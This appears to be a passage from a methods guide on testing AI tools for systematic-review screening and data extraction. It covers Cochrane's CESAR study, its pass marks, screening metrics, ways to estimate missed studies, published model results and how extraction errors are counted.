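Teams can create a similar problem themselves if they rewrite a prompt until it gives good results on a set of records and then report its score on those same records. Thomas and Hair recommend using separate datasets to develop and evaluate a prompt.

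A prospective test avoids most of the contamination, because the model can't have memorised decisions made after its training. The team first fixes the model, the prompt and the pass mark, then runs the tool on a review whose answers don't exist yet. Human reviewers make their decisions separately, and the team compares them with the tool's.

Updates of existing reviews offer weaker protection because the model may have seen the earlier version, with its eligibility criteria and included studies, and may recognise the authors' usual choices. The cleanest test counts only studies published after the model's training data end, but it is also the slowest because the team has to wait for enough of them to appear.

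### How CESAR tests tools in real reviews

The most ambitious prospective test so far is CESAR, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review methods. Its researchers are testing AI tools for abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. For each task, they compare people working without AI, people working with it, and the tool working alone. In the conventional method, which Cochrane calls dual-human, two people do the work.

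CESAR is an adaptive platform study. This design became well known during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers tested several treatments against one shared control group, and could drop treatments that failed and add new ones without starting a new trial. CESAR does the same with AI tools. Its principal investigator, Gartlehner, argues in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that the results of conventional evaluations may be out of date before anyone uses them.

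Gartlehner's April 2026 slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, set out the design. The researchers use a convenience sample of reviews and allocate the tools by block randomisation. They measure the time from the start of a task to a verified output, so the time people spend correcting a tool's work counts too. They also repeat each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the tool finds the same studies each time.

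The researchers grade errors by their likely consequences. A major error could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. A moderate error might affect how people interpret the data but doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion, and an inconsequential difference probably affects neither. They then examine how the errors affect the meta-analyses and certainty ratings. Gartlehner says no earlier study has tried to quantify these effects of AI on a review's findings.

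Cochrane received 48 proposals from developers. Its staff dropped tools that didn't cover screening or extraction, were not yet available, had not been evaluated or would cost too much, which left 18. They scored these, giving double weight to alignment with RAISE and to the quality of the developer's evaluations. Seven volunteers from the joint AI Methods Group removed two of the top nine because they had no public evaluation studies, then ranked the other seven. The top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, entered the study, and the remaining five went on a reserve list.

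The ranking didn't depend only on RAISE scores. Nested Knowledge has the highest score on Gartlehner's slides, 8 out of 10, but Laser AI was selected with a 6. Four tools with higher scores than Laser AI were not selected, including the autonomous tool otto-SR. Cochrane preferred tools that handle both screening and extraction, and passed over the only open-source finalist because it doesn't extract data. The assessors worked from information the developers supplied, so a place in CESAR is not evidence of accuracy, and Cochrane says it isn't an endorsement either.

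The study has a declared conflict of interest. RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He declares no personal relationship with either company. Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, fund the study, and Cochrane also pays both developers a small sum for taking part. Stopping rules set in advance limit how far these interests can influence the result. Such rules are especially important here because the planned analysis is exploratory and descriptive, which leaves the researchers room for interpretation.

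CESAR's researchers have not yet published interim or final results. Cochrane had planned interim analyses for mid-2026. On 16 September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings later in the year, and the University for Continuing Education Krems lists the project as running until 30 November.

Even good results might not hold for other teams, because Cochrane teams that volunteer for a methods study may check AI output more carefully than most. The sample may also be small, since review updates may contain few new studies. If each of 15 updates had six new studies, and the updates were divided between the two tools, each tool would be tested on only about 45 relevant studies.

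### CESAR's pass marks

Flemyng gives the thresholds at which the researchers stop using a tool.

| Measure | Futility boundary (point estimate) | Non-inferiority margin (95% confidence limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Data extraction: sensitivity | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Data extraction: major errors | Above 3% | Above 2% |
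| Usability score | Below 57 | Below 75 |

The futility boundary is the minimum acceptable performance, and the researchers compare it with the tool's measured score. The non-inferiority margin is the performance they hope for, and they compare it with the optimistic end of the score's 95 percent confidence interval. If even that end falls short, they reject the tool. For accuracy, falling short of either boundary is enough to reject it.

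Suppose a tool finds 46 of 50 relevant studies, or 92 percent, with a confidence interval of about 81 to 97 percent. Testing continues because the score is above the 80 percent futility boundary and the interval's upper limit is above 95 percent. Another tool finds 85 of 100, with an interval of about 77 to 91 percent. Its score is also above 80 percent, but testing stops because the upper limit is below 95 percent.

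The test did not show that the first tool finds 95 percent of studies. The tool's true sensitivity could be as low as 81 percent, and CESAR's rule keeps it only because the test was too small to rule out 95 percent. In non-inferiority drug trials, by contrast, a new treatment usually passes only if the pessimistic end of the interval is acceptable. CESAR's rule makes sense for deciding which tools deserve further testing, but a vaccine committee should not treat passing this rule as proof that a tool is safe to use unchecked.

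The method used to calculate the interval can also decide whether a tool stops or continues. If a tool finds 17 of 20 relevant studies, the Wilson method, used for the intervals above, gives an upper limit of 94.8 percent, so the tool stops. The more conservative exact method gives 96.8 percent, so the tool continues.

The error-rate row is ambiguous because the published table uses the upper confidence limit for every measure. That limit is the optimistic end for sensitivity but the pessimistic end for errors. Flemyng explains that a tool stops if "even the most optimistic estimate" can't reach the margin, which suggests using the lower limit for errors.

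A team that borrows these thresholds should say in its protocol whether it will compare the upper or the lower limit of the confidence interval with the 2 percent margin, because the choice can change the result. A tool that makes 5 major errors in 500 items has an error rate of 1 percent, with an interval of about 0.4 to 2.3 percent. If the upper limit counts, the tool stops, even though its measured rate is half the margin. If the lower limit counts, a tool with 14 major errors in 500 items continues despite an error rate of 2.8 percent, because its lower limit is about 1.7 percent.

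Abstract screening has no pass mark for specificity. A tool that kept every abstract would save no work, but it would stay clear of both boundaries because its sensitivity would be perfect. Only CESAR's other measures, such as precision, the proportion of records included, and the time taken, would show the problem.

The extraction thresholds also changed during the spring. Gartlehner's April slides from the National Academies' webinar *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) list 90 and 98 percent for sensitivity, and 3 and 2.5 percent for major errors. By June the thresholds were those in the table. The change does no harm if the researchers made it before they saw any accuracy data, and a dated protocol lets outsiders check whether they did.

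### Should the marks be the same for every review?

Flemyng says people who work on evidence synthesis have not agreed on how well a tool should perform or on how confident a team should be that it meets that standard.

CESAR's screening marks come mainly from a survey of what people in the field expect. The futility boundary is the 25th percentile of the answers, so three quarters of respondents wanted more, and the non-inferiority margin is the 75th percentile. Respondents may overestimate how well people do the same work. CESAR's rule would have stopped the single screeners in the Cochrane Crowd trial, because the upper limit for their sensitivity was 91.2 percent, but it would have let pairs continue. The mark is reasonable for Cochrane, where the tools are compared with two people, but it may be too strict for a rapid review with one screener.

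A good argument for fixed marks is that teams judge their own needs poorly. A team that wants to use a tool can describe almost any project as low-risk. Reviews also get reused, and an evidence map made for a research office may later be used in a vaccine committee's briefing papers. Common marks would let readers compare reviews and give developers a clear target. Flemyng thinks defined thresholds are essential to keep decisions consistent and prevent methods from deteriorating.

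The case for varying the pass marks is that the same percentage can have very different effects. At 95 percent sensitivity, a tool would miss about ten studies in an evidence map of 200, which hardly matters. In a review of eight studies, it would have a 34 percent chance of missing at least one. A single mark strict enough for the committee's review would rule out a tool that is useful to the research office, while a mark lenient enough to allow that tool would put the review at risk.

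The argument for varying the pass marks is stronger, but teams that vary them need a safeguard against wishful thinking. The AI-assisted process, including any human checks, should do at least as well as the human process it replaces. A team can raise the mark for a high-stakes decision, but should not set it below that minimum without telling readers. The team should write the mark into the protocol before the test, along with the number of relevant studies it needs, the type of confidence interval, and what it will do if the tool fails.

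Getting enough relevant studies is often the hardest part of testing a tool. To show with a 95 percent interval that a tool's sensitivity is at least 95 percent, a team needs about 73 relevant studies, and the tool must find all of them. A booster review with eight studies is too small for this, so the team would have to combine results from prospective tests on similar reviews or have a person read the records the tool excluded.

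## Measuring whether the tool misses relevant studies

A review can miss a relevant study if the search doesn't retrieve it or if screening wrongly excludes it. A test of a screening tool measures only the studies missed in screening, because the tool never receives those the search failed to find.

### How the two losses multiply

Suppose that 111 existing studies are relevant to a review. The search returns 10,000 records, including 100 of the 111, so its sensitivity is 90 percent. The screening tool keeps 95 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 95 percent. For the whole process, the two figures multiply:

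0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

The review has missed about one in seven relevant studies, although the tool's own test result looks good. Even a perfect screening tool could not raise the share of relevant studies found above 90 percent.

A search can easily lose that many. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall et al., 2019) checked 16,088 studies from 2,512 Cochrane reviews and found 88.6 percent of them in PubMed, the largest free medical database. A real PubMed search would find fewer, because no search string retrieves every relevant study in the database. By its own figures, Elicit has 95 percent recall for its search and 97 percent sensitivity for its screening. Even if both figures held for a new review, the review would lose about 8 percent of the relevant studies.

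The missed studies may also differ from the ones that remain. Authors tend to put positive findings in the abstract, so a search for an outcome, or a tool that screens abstracts, may miss papers that measured the outcome and found no effect. *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* examines how this can inflate a pooled estimate.

Full-text screening adds a third factor to the multiplication, and good results at earlier stages are no evidence about this one. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, used the platform Nested Knowledge to repeat a finished review of the costs of pancreatic cancer. The tool's recall was 82 to 87 percent in abstract screening. The platform could not yet screen full texts, so the team improvised a method from its data-extraction prompts, which found only 17 of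 the 61 studies in the original review.

### Four measures from one example

The rest of the worked example concerns screening alone. The tool keeps 1,500 of the 10,000 records, and 95 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool kept** | 95 | 1,405 | 1,500 |
| **Tool excluded** | 5 | 8,495 | 8,500 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- Sensitivity is 95 / 100, or 95 percent.
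- Precision is 95 / 1,500, or 6.3 percent.
- Specificity is 8,495 / 9,900, or 85.8 percent.

The fourth measure, work saved over sampling (WSS), compares the tool with reading a random part of the pile. A person who read a random 95 percent of the records would find about 95 percent of the relevant ones and save 5 percent of the reading. The tool finds just as many and saves 85 percent of the reading, so its advantage is 80 percentage points. In general:

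WSS = (records excluded / all records) − (1 − sensitivity)

Here that is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80.

A tool with a high WSS can still miss many relevant studies. A stricter tool might keep only 500 records, 85 of them relevant. It would save 95 percent of the reading but miss 15 percent of the relevant studies. Its WSS would also be 0.80, even though it would miss three times as many relevant studies.

Precision can mislead if relevant records are more common in the test than in the real review. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on decisions from their own review of AI in computer-science teaching. Its precision was 89 percent on a test set where 30 percent of the abstracts were relevant, but 2.7 percent on the remaining 8,277 records, of which only 34 were relevant. Sensitivity fell only from 94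 to 91 percent. The model kept about 1,150 records to find 31 of the 34 studies, which is close to the worked example and still leaves reviewers far fewer records to read.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the example it is (95 + 8,495) / 10,000, or 85.9 percent. A tool that excluded every record would miss all 100 relevant records and still score 99 percent, because the other 9,900 are irrelevant.

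Published tests also show that a model can have high accuracy and still miss most of the relevant studies. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed the results of nine language models on a software-engineering review with 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 94.4 percent, but missed 63 percent of the relevant studies. Excluding every record would have given an accuracy of 94.7 percent. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 81.7 percent but missed 6 percent of the relevant studies.

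Agreement with human reviewers has the same flaw. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, a review protocol, sets a pass mark of 98 percent agreement between a language model and two people on batches of 300 abstracts. If 1 percent of the abstracts are relevant, a batch contains about three relevant ones, and a model that excluded all 300 would pass with 99 percent agreement.

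Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd also examined 29 papers that tested language models for screening. Seventeen reported accuracy, and only seven gave the full two-by-two table. Five claimed to measure the work saved, but none of the five accounted for the consequences of missed studies.

Their ten recommendations start with Lost Evidence, the share of relevant studies the model misses (one minus sensitivity). A team using a model in a review should set the maximum acceptable loss in advance, test the model on a random sample, and change the prompt or return the work to people if the loss is too high. It should publish the full table for every model and prompt, with confidence intervals, any inconsistency between runs, and the risk that the model had seen the answers. A record the model can't classify should count as kept, because a person will have to read it. The remaining recommendations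 cover sharing prompts and code, and comparing the model with older software where possible.

For ranking models, Madeyski and colleagues propose a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *TP* be the relevant records a tool keeps, *FN* the relevant ones it excludes, *FP* the irrelevant ones it keeps and *TN* the irrelevant ones it excludes. Then:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

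The result is 1 for perfect screening and about 0 for guessing. The weighted version multiplies *TP* and *FN* by a number *w*, so that missing a relevant study lowers the result more than keeping an irrelevant one. Madeyski and colleagues suggest a default *w* of 10 but admit they have no independent justification for it.

A weight of 10 is much too low for a vaccine committee. At that weight, the tool in the worked example scores 0.57 and the stricter tool scores 0.73, even though the stricter tool misses 15 studies instead of 5. The stricter tool ranks lower only when *w* exceeds about 100. Few committees would accept losing ten more studies to spare the team 990 irrelevant records, which would take about 16 hours to read at a minute each. Setting a limit on missed studies first avoids this problem, because a limit of 5 percent rules out the stricter tool before anyone ranks the tools.

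### Estimating misses when nobody knows the answer

In a new review, the team knows that the tool kept 1,500 records, 95 of them relevant, and excluded 8,500, but not that five of the excluded records were also relevant.

The usual check is to read a random sample of the excluded records. Suppose the team reads 300 and finds nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the excluded records were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the excluded records are relevant. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the sample size.)

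One percent of 8,500 is 85 studies. The sample therefore can't rule out that the tool found 95 relevant studies and missed 85, which would make its sensitivity 95 / 180, or about 53 percent.

A sample can also contain no missed studies even when the tool has done badly. If the tool missed five studies among the 8,500, a sample of 300 has an 84 percent chance of containing none of them. If it missed 50, which would mean a sensitivity of only 66 percent, the chance is still about 17 percent.

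Larger samples give better guarantees, at a price. The table assumes that the sample contains no relevant study.

| Excluded records read | Most studies the tool could have missed (95% confidence) | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 90% |
| 3,400 | 5 | 95% |

To guarantee 95 percent, the team would have to read 40 percent of the excluded records and find nothing. Since the tool missed five relevant studies, a sample that large would probably contain one or two of them. The team would recover those studies but would not get its guarantee. These figures also hold only if the people reading the sample recognise every relevant record, but single screeners miss about 13 percent of them.

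Checking the tool against known studies takes less work. Before the search, the team lists studies it already knows to be relevant, for example from earlier reviews or from experts, and keeps them out of the prompt. It then checks whether each one appears in the search results and whether the tool keeps it. If the tool keeps all of 20 known studies, its sensitivity is probably above 86 percent, provided those studies are typical of all the relevant ones. They often aren't, because well-known studies tend to have clear abstracts and appear in major databases.

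Citation searching can reveal both kinds of loss. The team checks the reference lists of the included studies and later papers that cite them. Suppose this turns up 40 relevant studies, and the review already includes 34 of them. The original process then found an estimated 85 percent of the relevant studies. If four of the six missing studies were never among the 10,000 records, and the tool excluded the other two, the search needs more attention than the tool.

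This estimate uses the logic of capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to count animals. Marshall and colleagues used it to check how completely they had matched studies to PubMed. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss different studies. But both will miss an obscure report that nobody cites, so the true figure is probably lower than 85 percent.

### When to stop reading a ranked list

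Some tools rank records by likely relevance and leave the team to decide when to stop reading. Stopping after a fixed share of the list risks missing relevant studies. *Evaluating the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Systematic Review Abstract Screening* compared six free tools on a finished review of urban planning and public health. After 25 percent of the records, none of the tools had found more than half of the studies the review had included.

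Another simple rule is to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Suppose the team has read 3,000 of 10,000 records and found 95 relevant studies, and another 20 remain among the 7,000 unread. If the ranking no longer separates those 20 from the rest, the next 50 records have an 87 percent chance of containing none of them. The team would usually stop with 17 percent of the relevant studies still missing.

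A statistical stopping rule begins with a target, such as 95 percent sensitivity. A team that has found 95 relevant studies would miss that target if six or more remained among the 7,000 unread records. The team therefore stops following the ranking and reads those records in random order. If six relevant studies remained, the chance of finding none of them in the first *n* records would be about (1 − *n* / 7,000)⁶, which falls below 5 percent at roughly 2,750 records. The team stops there if it has found no more relevant studies. If it finds one earlier, it adds the study to the total and recalculates.

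The team would then have read 5,750 records and skipped 4,250, whereas it could have skipped 7,000 by stopping at once. With a target of 90 percent, it would need to read only about 1,670 random records. These calculations are slightly optimistic if the team checks repeatedly whether it can stop, so the protocol should set the target and when to check in advance.

### What tests of recent models found

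The sensitivity of recent models varies greatly between reviews. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on a Cochrane review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) used newer models on a review of what people's gaze means in social situations. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* covers three models and five reviews.

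| Test | Reviews | Reference standard | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagerberg and colleagues | 1 (790 records, 93 relevant) | Cochrane authors' decisions, partly corrected | GPT-5: 95–99%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 98–100% |
| Figalová and colleagues | 1 (1,131 records, 316 known to be relevant) | One person's reading of the full texts | GPT-5.4: 67–83%; Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro: 66–84% |
| *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection* | 5 (485 to 3,966 records each) | Human reviewers' decisions | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1: 90–100%; Qwen 2.5: 77–89% |

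In the first two rows, the ranges come from different ways of running the models on one review, and in the third they come from different reviews. The newest models have the lowest scores, probably because their task was harder. A screener can usually tell from an abstract whether a study is a randomised trial of stem cells, but whether a study treats gaze as socially meaningful is a matter of interpretation. The two human screening arrangements in the gaze review also found only 82 and 83 percent of the relevant records.

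Even a single model's miss rate can vary widely between reviews. In the software-engineering reviews that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, GPT-4.1 mini missed 44 percent of the relevant studies in one review and 80 percent in another.

The number of records a model receives at once can also affect how many relevant ones it finds. When Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 files of about 100 records, it found 83 percent of the relevant ones, compared with 67 percent when they gave it all 1,131 at once. In the stem-cell test, GPT-5 mini found 88 percent of the relevant records with 200 per prompt but only 48 percent with 400, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98 percent with all 790. A team should therefore test the set-up it plans to use.

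Repeating the same set-up can also change which relevant records the tool finds, even when the overall percentage stays about the same. Two GPT-5.4 runs with the same prompt and files each found about 83 percent of the relevant records, but 29 relevant records appeared in only one of the two runs.

The reference standards can make the models look better than they are. In the stem-cell test, two reviewers rechecked the records on which the models consistently disagreed with the Cochrane review, and changed five from relevant to irrelevant. The changes may well have been right, but if those five had still counted as relevant, a model that excluded them could have scored no more than 95 percent. Some models may also have seen the published review in training. The confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro at 100 records per prompt is 100 to 100 percent, but it covers only repeated runs on the same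 records and doesn't indicate how the model would do on another review.

Figalová and colleagues checked the full text of a record only if at least one of four screeners (two human, two AI) had kept it. Any relevant study that all four missed is not among the 316, so each screener's true sensitivity could be lower than measured.

The choice of which human decisions to measure the tool against can matter even more. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports that GPT-4o kept every study that a review on loss of pleasure finally included. Its sensitivity ranged from 58 to 100 percent when measured against the records that people had kept after reading only the abstract. The final list is the better standard because people later rejected the other records, but it leaves out any study that they wrongly excluded at the start.

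The autonomous tool otto-SR has the best result across several reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a sensitivity of 96.7 percent for the tool and 81.7 percent for people, and the conference abstract adds that the test covered 32,357 records from five reviews. The human figure is well below the 97.5 percent that pairs reached in the Cochrane Crowd trial, so the size of the tool's lead depends on which people it is compared with. In the 12 Cochrane reviews it redid, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies, so at least seven reviews lost none, but the median doesn't show how many the other five may have lost.

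### First reviewer, second reviewer or sole excluder

The same tool can make a review better or worse depending on its role. The table pairs the tool from the worked example with a person who finds 86.6 percent of relevant studies, the rate for single reviewers in the Cochrane Crowd trial. The figures are calculated as if the tool and the person miss studies independently of each other.

| Role of the tool | Abstracts a person reads | Expected sensitivity |
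|---|---|---|
| Sole excluder: everything it keeps goes to full-text review | 0 | 95% |
| First reviewer: a person then screens what it kept | 1,500 | 82% |
| Second reviewer: a record stays if either the tool or the person keeps it | 10,000 | 99% |

Having a person screen the studies the tool selected makes the result worse, because she can remove relevant studies but never sees the five relevant ones that the tool excluded.

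The tool can replace a second human reviewer, but the first reviewer still has just as much to read. In the gaze review, the lead author and a team of four students together found 98.1 percent of the known relevant records. The lead author paired with GPT-5.4 found 97.2 percent, with almost the same number of records to read in full. The students paired with the same model found only 93.7 percent. All three figures are somewhat too high, because the reference standard leaves out any relevant records that all four screeners missed.

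Running the same model twice is a poor substitute. Together, the two GPT-5.4 runs found 87 percent of the relevant records, because both runs missed 40 of the same studies. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found 97 percent.

Some teams let the tool screen first and have a person check everything it excludes, which guards against missed studies but saves little reading. The scoping review *Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Supplementation in Multiple Sclerosis Management* used GPT-5.5 this way.

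A tool should exclude records on its own only if tests on similar records show that it misses acceptably few relevant studies. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* tested two Llama models on a sample and measured recall of 67.5 and 80 percent. The reviewers concluded that neither model could exclude records on its own, and had people settle disagreements and uncertain cases.

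### Why some missed studies matter more than others

Sensitivity counts every study equally, although a meta-analysis gives some studies more weight than others. Suppose six trials compare hospital admissions with and without a booster. One large trial has a risk ratio of 0.90 and a weight of 100. Two medium trials each have a risk ratio of 0.70 and a weight of 30, and three small trials each have a risk ratio of 0.60 and a weight of 5. The weighted average, calculated on the logarithms of the risk ratios, changes as follows depending on which trials the tool misses.

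| Trials in the analysis | Share of trials found | Pooled risk ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 100% | 0.80 (0.69 to 0.92) |
| Without the three small trials | 50% | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.96) |
| Without the large trial | 83% | 0.68 (0.54 to 0.85) |

A tool that misses the three small trials has a sensitivity of 50 percent, but the estimated reduction in admissions barely changes, from 20 to 18 percent. If the tool misses only the large trial, its sensitivity is 83 percent, but the estimated reduction rises to 32 percent. A committee relying on that estimate might recommend a booster because it greatly overestimates the benefit.

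Small trials can still matter because they may be the only ones that included frail people or recorded a rare side effect. Many meta-analyses also use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials and gives small trials more weight than in this example.

Marshall and colleagues measured how missing studies affect results by recalculating 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses with some studies removed. Leaving out trials with fewer than 50 participants removed 23 percent of the studies, but the pooled odds ratio changed by less than 5 percent in 68 percent of the meta-analyses. Leaving out studies that were not in PubMed removed 11 percent of the studies, and the odds ratio changed by less than 5 percent in 81 percent of the meta-analyses. In about 10 percent, however, it changed by at least 20 percent or no usable data remained. Half of the meta-analyses had four studies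 or fewer, so losing one could affect the result.

Marshall and colleagues also cite a survey in which guideline developers and policy makers said they would accept a median risk of 10 percent that a rapid review gives the wrong answer. If a 20 percent change counts as a wrong answer, searching only PubMed brings the risk close to that limit, even before any studies are missed in screening. Marshall and colleagues consider a PubMed-only search suitable for urgent questions or scoping reviews, but prefer a fuller search for national guidelines.

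When reviewers test a tool on a finished review, they can measure how much the studies it misses would change the results. *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening* describes rerunning meta-analyses without the studies that a partly automated process would have missed. In a new review, the team can't do this for studies it has never found, but it can calculate how large a missing trial would have to be, and how different its result, to change the recommendation. If one medium-sized trial would be enough, the team should have someone read all the excluded records before the committee meets.

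## Checking extracted data, quality ratings and conclusions

A review can include every relevant study and still mislead a committee if the extracted numbers, quality ratings or conclusions are wrong. Evaluators can check most extracted numbers against the paper, so testing extraction mainly means counting errors carefully. Ratings and conclusions are harder to test because experts may disagree about them.

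### Defining fields and counting errors

Testing data extraction starts with defining each field. For the field "number admitted to hospital", a booster trial might report admissions for COVID-19 and for any cause, after three and six months, for everyone randomised and for those who completed the course, which gives eight possible numbers. The definition has to specify the cause, the time and the group, and whether to count people or admissions, since one person may be admitted twice. Otherwise the tool and the reviewer may copy different numbers that are both correct, and the test will count the mismatch as an error even though the vague definition caused it.

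Testers should count omissions, wrong values and invented values separately. Reviewers can see and fill a blank left by an omission, but they may not notice a wrong value because it looks just like a right one. Invented values appear where a paper reports nothing, so a test can detect them only if it includes fields that some papers leave unreported. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 5.2 percent of the model's answers were false, and false answers were more common for items the source papers did not report.

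AI tools seem to rarely make up data outright. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the most common error was entering "not specified" for information that the source paper did contain. When the model entered a wrong value, it had usually taken it from elsewhere in the source paper, for example by giving the number of participants at the start as the number at follow-up. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, and 79 of those were participant numbers.

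The following invented example covers 1,000 fields.

| What the paper contains | What the tool did | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Copied it correctly | 720 |
| A value | Left the field blank (omission) | 50 |
| A value | Entered a different one (wrong value) | 30 |
| No value | Left the field blank, correctly | 194 |
| No value | Entered one anyway (invented value) | 6 |

Accuracy is 91 percent, or (720 + 194) / 1,000. The other scores depend on how the testers treat the 30 wrong values. Sensitivity is 90 percent (720 / 800) if wrong values count as misses, and 94 percent (750 / 800) if only blanks do. Precision is 95 percent (720 / 756) if wrong values count against it, and 99 percent (720 / 726) if only invented values do.

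The word "hallucination" causes similar confusion because papers define it differently. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues report that their tool hallucinated nothing in the pancreatic cancer review, although on average 13 percent of its extractions were incorrect, including 25 percent of those for costs. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, use "hallucinated" for incorrect values, wrong units and answers that are too vague. By that definition, Wang-Silvanto and colleagues' tool hallucinated often.

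Testers also need to grade errors by their consequences, as CESAR's researchers do. The most direct way is to run the analysis twice, once with the correct data and once with the data the tool extracted. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a study of intercropping (growing crops together), refitted a published regression with each model's extracted data to see whether the scientific conclusion changed. The researchers matched each model's records to the correct ones using only the experimental design, so that correct results could not leak into the test.

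*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year research programme that checked 51,352 data points. The AI extracted data less completely from studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. If mainly non-significant results are missing, a pooled estimate will exaggerate the benefit of a treatment.

### Building the reference standard

Evaluators usually establish the right answers by having two people or teams extract the data separately and a third person settle disagreements by checking the paper. The third person shouldn't know which answers came from the AI. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 children's trials, has a team member first remove phrases that could reveal which answers are the AI's, such as a note that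 the median age is given because the mean was unavailable.

The adjudicator in that test will check only the items on which the AI-assisted and human-only teams disagree. This saves a lot of work, but the same wrong answer from both teams will count as correct. If the teams agree on 80 percent of the test's 4,400 independent items and 2 percent of those shared answers are wrong, both teams will get credit for about 70 errors. Checking a random sample of agreed items would show how common such errors are.

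The protocol also sensibly counts an error and any errors it causes as one. If a team picks the wrong primary outcome, the time point and result will be wrong too, but the researchers will count one error instead of three.

Using an old review's data table as the reference standard takes less work but is less reliable. In the test of a customised ChatGPT, the model was right and the human reviewer wrong in 14 fields of one review (3.25 percent) and 4 fields of another (1.16 percent). Spot checks may not find all the errors in such a table. For a study of bias ratings in Cochrane reviews, seven researchers copied the data by hand, and a check of a random 10 percent found only a few discrepancies. When software later extracted all the data again, it revealed 34 discrepancies that needed correcting.

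When two language models agree with each other but not with the human reference answers, this can also be a sign of mistakes in the reference. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), two language models agreed 87.1 percent of the time on whether a study extended an existing disease spread model, but agreed with the human answers only 77.6 and 80.0 percent of the time. Both models may have made the same mistake, so their agreement is a reason to recheck the study but isn't enough to change the answer.

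### The test inside six reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a study within a review (SWAR) conducted in six ongoing systematic reviews. In the AI-assisted arm, Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. In the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators compared the answers from both arms without knowing which method had produced them. The reviews supplied 63 studies and 9,341 data elements.

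| | AI-assisted (95% CI) | Human-only (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% (90.4 to 91.6) | 89.0% (88.3 to 89.6) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% (88.6 to 90.1) | 86.5% (85.7 to 87.3) |
| Precision | 99.2% (99.0 to 99.4) | 98.9% (98.6 to 99.1) |
| Incorrect data | 9.0% (8.4 to 9.6) | 11.0% (10.4 to 11.7) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2 to 2.8) | 2.7% (2.4 to 3.1) |

Missed items were the most common error in both arms. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 43 hours over 63 studies if each saved that much. Gartlehner and colleagues caution that it was difficult to track time consistently.

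The study supports using Claude with a human checker, but its main results don't show how many errors Claude made before the check. The accuracy advantage is also less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but one confusing paper can cause many errors.

Deciding what counted as an error took judgement too. The two arms gave different answers for 22.8 percent of items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0 percent. The adjudicators must therefore have accepted both answers for at least 2.8 percent of items, or about 260.

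At 148 items per study, a review of eight cohort studies would still contain about 30 major errors with AI assistance, compared with 32 without it. Not all of these errors would affect the main result, since many items only describe the studies.

### Would people pass CESAR?

CESAR drops a tool if its extraction sensitivity is below 92 percent. Both arms of the SWAR fall short, the AI-assisted one by 2.6 percentage points and the human-only one by 5.5. Their major-error rates are below CESAR's 3 percent boundary, but both arms fail its stricter 2 percent margin because even the lower ends of their confidence intervals are above 2 percent. In his April slides, Gartlehner credits the SWAR as the basis for the major-error limits.

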